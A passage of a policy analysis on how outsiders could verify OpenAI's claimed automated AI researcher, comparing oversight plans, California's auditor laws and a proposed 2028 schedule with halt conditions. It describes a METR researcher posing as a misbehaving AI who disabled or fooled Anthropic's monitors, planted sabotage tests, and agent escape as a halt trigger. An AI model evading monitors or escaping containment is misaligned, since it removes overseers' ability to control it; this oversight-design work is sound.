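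METR also tried assessing several companies at once in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the risks from misaligned agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This is the closest existing example of the periodic assessments in OpenAI's blueprint, but it took place months before OpenAI said it had built a research intern, so it couldn't test that claim.

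The table compares the main proposals with Anthropic's policy.

| Plan | Who supplies the data | Who checks | Who sees the findings | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's periodic assessments | Developers | Assessors certified by CAISI | CAISI, which informs policymakers | Advice; CAISI can't block a release |
| Ball's verification bodies | Developers | Private bodies under federal oversight | The public and the government | Possible loss of insurance |
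| Khan's alternative | Developers | Government staff | Depends on the law | Depends on the law |
| Chan and colleagues' reporting | Developers | Not specified | Governments; perhaps industry totals for the public | Governments decide |
| Anthropic's external review | Anthropic | Reviewer approved by its trust | The public, without confidential details | Anthropic decides |

### Objections to the blueprint

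Khan's main objection is to the order of steps in OpenAI's plan. Many of the duties in it depend on measurements, definitions and assessors that don't yet exist and could take years to create. For example, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies had to report.

OpenAI accepts that CAISI should take on new work gradually, but it also wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks once the federal framework is "in place". If Congress did this before CAISI had working measurements and assessors, companies would lose their duties under laws such as SB 53 before anything effective had replaced those duties. Lawyers could also argue for years about which state laws covered "the same frontier safety risks".

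The argument for federal rules is that developers could follow one set of standards instead of several. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, is open to replacing state rules with federal ones, but fears that Congress would bar states from dealing with any frontier risks in return for modest transparency requirements, and then never pass anything stronger. He would override only state rules similar to the new federal ones. Congress could reduce the danger further by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement was working.

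A related worry is that OpenAI would help write the rules that apply to it. CAISI would formally be in charge of measuring RSI, but it would work with developers and rely on their data. Khan argues that whoever chooses the measure also decides what counts as dangerous. If CAISI measured agent-workdays, a company could look much closer to RSI just by running more agents. The same company might look far from RSI if CAISI instead measured success on multi-day tasks done without help.

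CAISI has to consult the companies because they employ most of the people who understand these systems. Khan proposes publishing the methods, having independent experts test them, and leaving the final choice to CAISI. That would make it harder for a company to quietly push a measure that suits it.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with. Companies have legitimate ones, such as methods that a rival could copy, but the blueprint would let them redact their public reports to protect security, trade secrets and "proprietary information", and the last term could cover almost anything. Khan suggests giving a regulator the complete version and appointing someone to settle disputes about redactions.

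Reviewers could also tell readers whether the redacted material affects the conclusions. In its report on four companies, METR wrote that none of the redacted material was important to its conclusions, apart from any exceptions it noted. But when METR assessed the pace of research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A reviewer's statement is useful in such a case, but the public still has to trust the reviewer's judgment.

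Companies would normally hire and pay their own auditors, who might go easy on a client to keep the work. Khan's remedies include changing auditors regularly and having someone other than the company choose them. A company could also pay its audit fees into a fund run by CAISI, so that it couldn't punish an assessor for a harsh report.

CAISI may not have enough money or staff for its new duties. Khan reads a draft House bill as implying about $100 million a year for the agency, and expects most of the difficulty to come from hiring experts and building secure computing facilities. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could release its model once the evaluation deadline passed, so a staff shortage would make the evaluation easier to avoid. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead.

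OpenAI would not let CAISI block a release, even if CAISI finished its evaluation on time. This keeps a single government office from controlling which models the public can use. Mowshowitz expects that if an evaluation revealed a serious enough danger, the government would act and the major developers would cooperate, even without a formal blocking power. That is plausible in an obvious emergency, but much less so if experts disputed the warning.

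Anthropic's rival plan, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse deployments that failed its tests. Even this power would do little to restrict an automated researcher used only inside the company, unless the law counted internal use as deployment.

### The Microsoft panel

OpenAI once agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration it made that it had achieved AGI. This was part of its October 2025 agreement with Microsoft, its largest partner. According to the companies' descriptions, quoted by Willison, Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last until AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

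OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, while Microsoft had a reason to deny that OpenAI had reached it. Each company could accept a panel because it couldn't trust the other to judge fairly. Outsiders have no contract with OpenAI, so they lack the bargaining power to get a similar panel for its automated researcher.

The clause lasted about six months. Microsoft and OpenAI said in February 2026 that the definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged, but dropped the clause when they amended their agreement on 27 April. The new terms also let OpenAI offer all its services through any cloud provider (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). The companies could abandon the panel without anyone else's consent because it existed to settle a dispute between them. An agreement to verify the 2028 goal would last longer if OpenAI needed consent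 from a public representative, such as a state attorney general, to cancel it.

### Where the law stands

California has started to regulate outside assessors of AI. Its legislature passed SB 813 on 30 August 2026, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September together with AB 1405. *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (Ramos) reports that the governor's office called the two laws the nation's first standards for such assessments.

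Under SB 813, California will set up a system to approve independent verification organisations, which can assess models and their safeguards (ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*). AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive. These laws could give companies and governments a choice of qualified assessors, but that alone would not make OpenAI hire one to check its automated researcher.

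OpenAI endorsed both bills before Newsom signed them. Lehane wrote that the company would prefer that federal law require such assessments, but that California could set an example until Congress acted. He added that the recent jump in AI capabilities had changed OpenAI's mind about some of the bills it was endorsing.

A June 2026 federal executive order set up voluntary checks of models before release. The same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which includes incident reporting and would override some state laws.

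Anthropic also circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web reported that, under the draft, the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court, and evaluators wouldn't need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The requirement to prove imminent risk would be especially hard to meet for automated research, where the harm might come from a later model that doesn't exist yet.

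Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. The publication Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but it would still need President Trump's signature. Even if Congress passed a law in early 2027, CAISI would have only about a year to choose its measurements and certify assessors before March 2028. A voluntary agreement with OpenAI could start sooner.

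### A schedule for March 2028

Under such an agreement, CAISI would choose the assessor and OpenAI would pay the costs through a fund it didn't control. If CAISI declined, California's attorney general could choose one of the organisations approved under SB 813, once there were any. The work could follow this timetable:

| Date | What happens | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| By 31 March 2027 | OpenAI fixes the definition of its automated researcher, the rules for counting human help, and the conditions for a halt | The public |
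| 31 July and 31 October 2027; 31 January and 30 April 2028 | OpenAI reports on the previous quarter | The assessor and CAISI; the public gets the main totals |
| Every six months, plus one surprise visit | The assessor checks records and tests monitoring at OpenAI | CAISI gets the full findings; the public gets a summary |
| 31 March 2028 | OpenAI hands over a fixed version of the system, and the 40-question trial begins | The assessor |
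| 29 June 2028 | The system's last answers are due | The assessor |
| 30 September 2028 | The assessor publishes its verdict | The public |

Each quarterly report would give the outcome of every research task that OpenAI estimated would take a person at least three days, and how much people had helped with each one. It would also cover OpenAI's computing power, any security incidents, and how much of the agents' riskiest work people had reviewed.

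On each visit, the assessor would choose 60 tasks at random from those that OpenAI said the system had completed without help, and read their full logs. If people had secretly helped with 5% of these tasks, the assessor would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). The assessor would also compare the list of tasks with records of what had run on OpenAI's chips, in case the company had left out failures.

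Outsiders have already done something similar to the monitoring test. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled Anthropic's existing monitors with modest effort (METR, 2026). However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR therefore thought it would be very hard for current models to do the same.

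The agreement would require a halt if any of these things happened:

- An agent escaped from a test environment or broke into another organisation's systems.
- OpenAI's monitors caught fewer than 45 of 50 sabotage attempts planted by the assessor.
- More than a tenth of the agents' high-risk changes took effect without the human review that OpenAI's rules required.
- OpenAI withheld records or sent a quarterly report more than two weeks late.

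The limit of 45 allows for some bad luck. Monitors that normally catch 95% of attempts would fail the test about 4% of the time, and monitors that catch only 80% would pass it about 5% of the time. The assessor would have to change the attempts for each visit so that OpenAI couldn't train its monitors to recognise them.

During a halt, agents couldn't start a training experiment on any model unless a person had approved that particular experiment. OpenAI would have two days to put this into effect and couldn't use the freed chips for other capabilities research. Staff could still test repairs, but the assessor would check the purpose of those jobs. The halt would end when the assessor confirmed that the problem was fixed.

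The assessor would have 14 days to examine each repair, with one 14-day extension if it needed more time. If it still hadn't decided, the safety committee of OpenAI's foundation would decide and publish its reasons. This would prevent a slow assessor from stopping the work indefinitely, without letting OpenAI restart automatically when a deadline passed.

OpenAI could make the halt conditions legally binding by including them in its SB 53 safety framework. To stop OpenAI from later changing the framework on its own, the agreement should also require 90 days' notice of any change and the consent of California's attorney general.

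Any halt would extend the research deadline by the same number of days. If OpenAI stopped for 28 days to repair its monitors, it would have until 28 April 2028 to hand over the system, and outsiders wouldn't count the delay as a missed goal.
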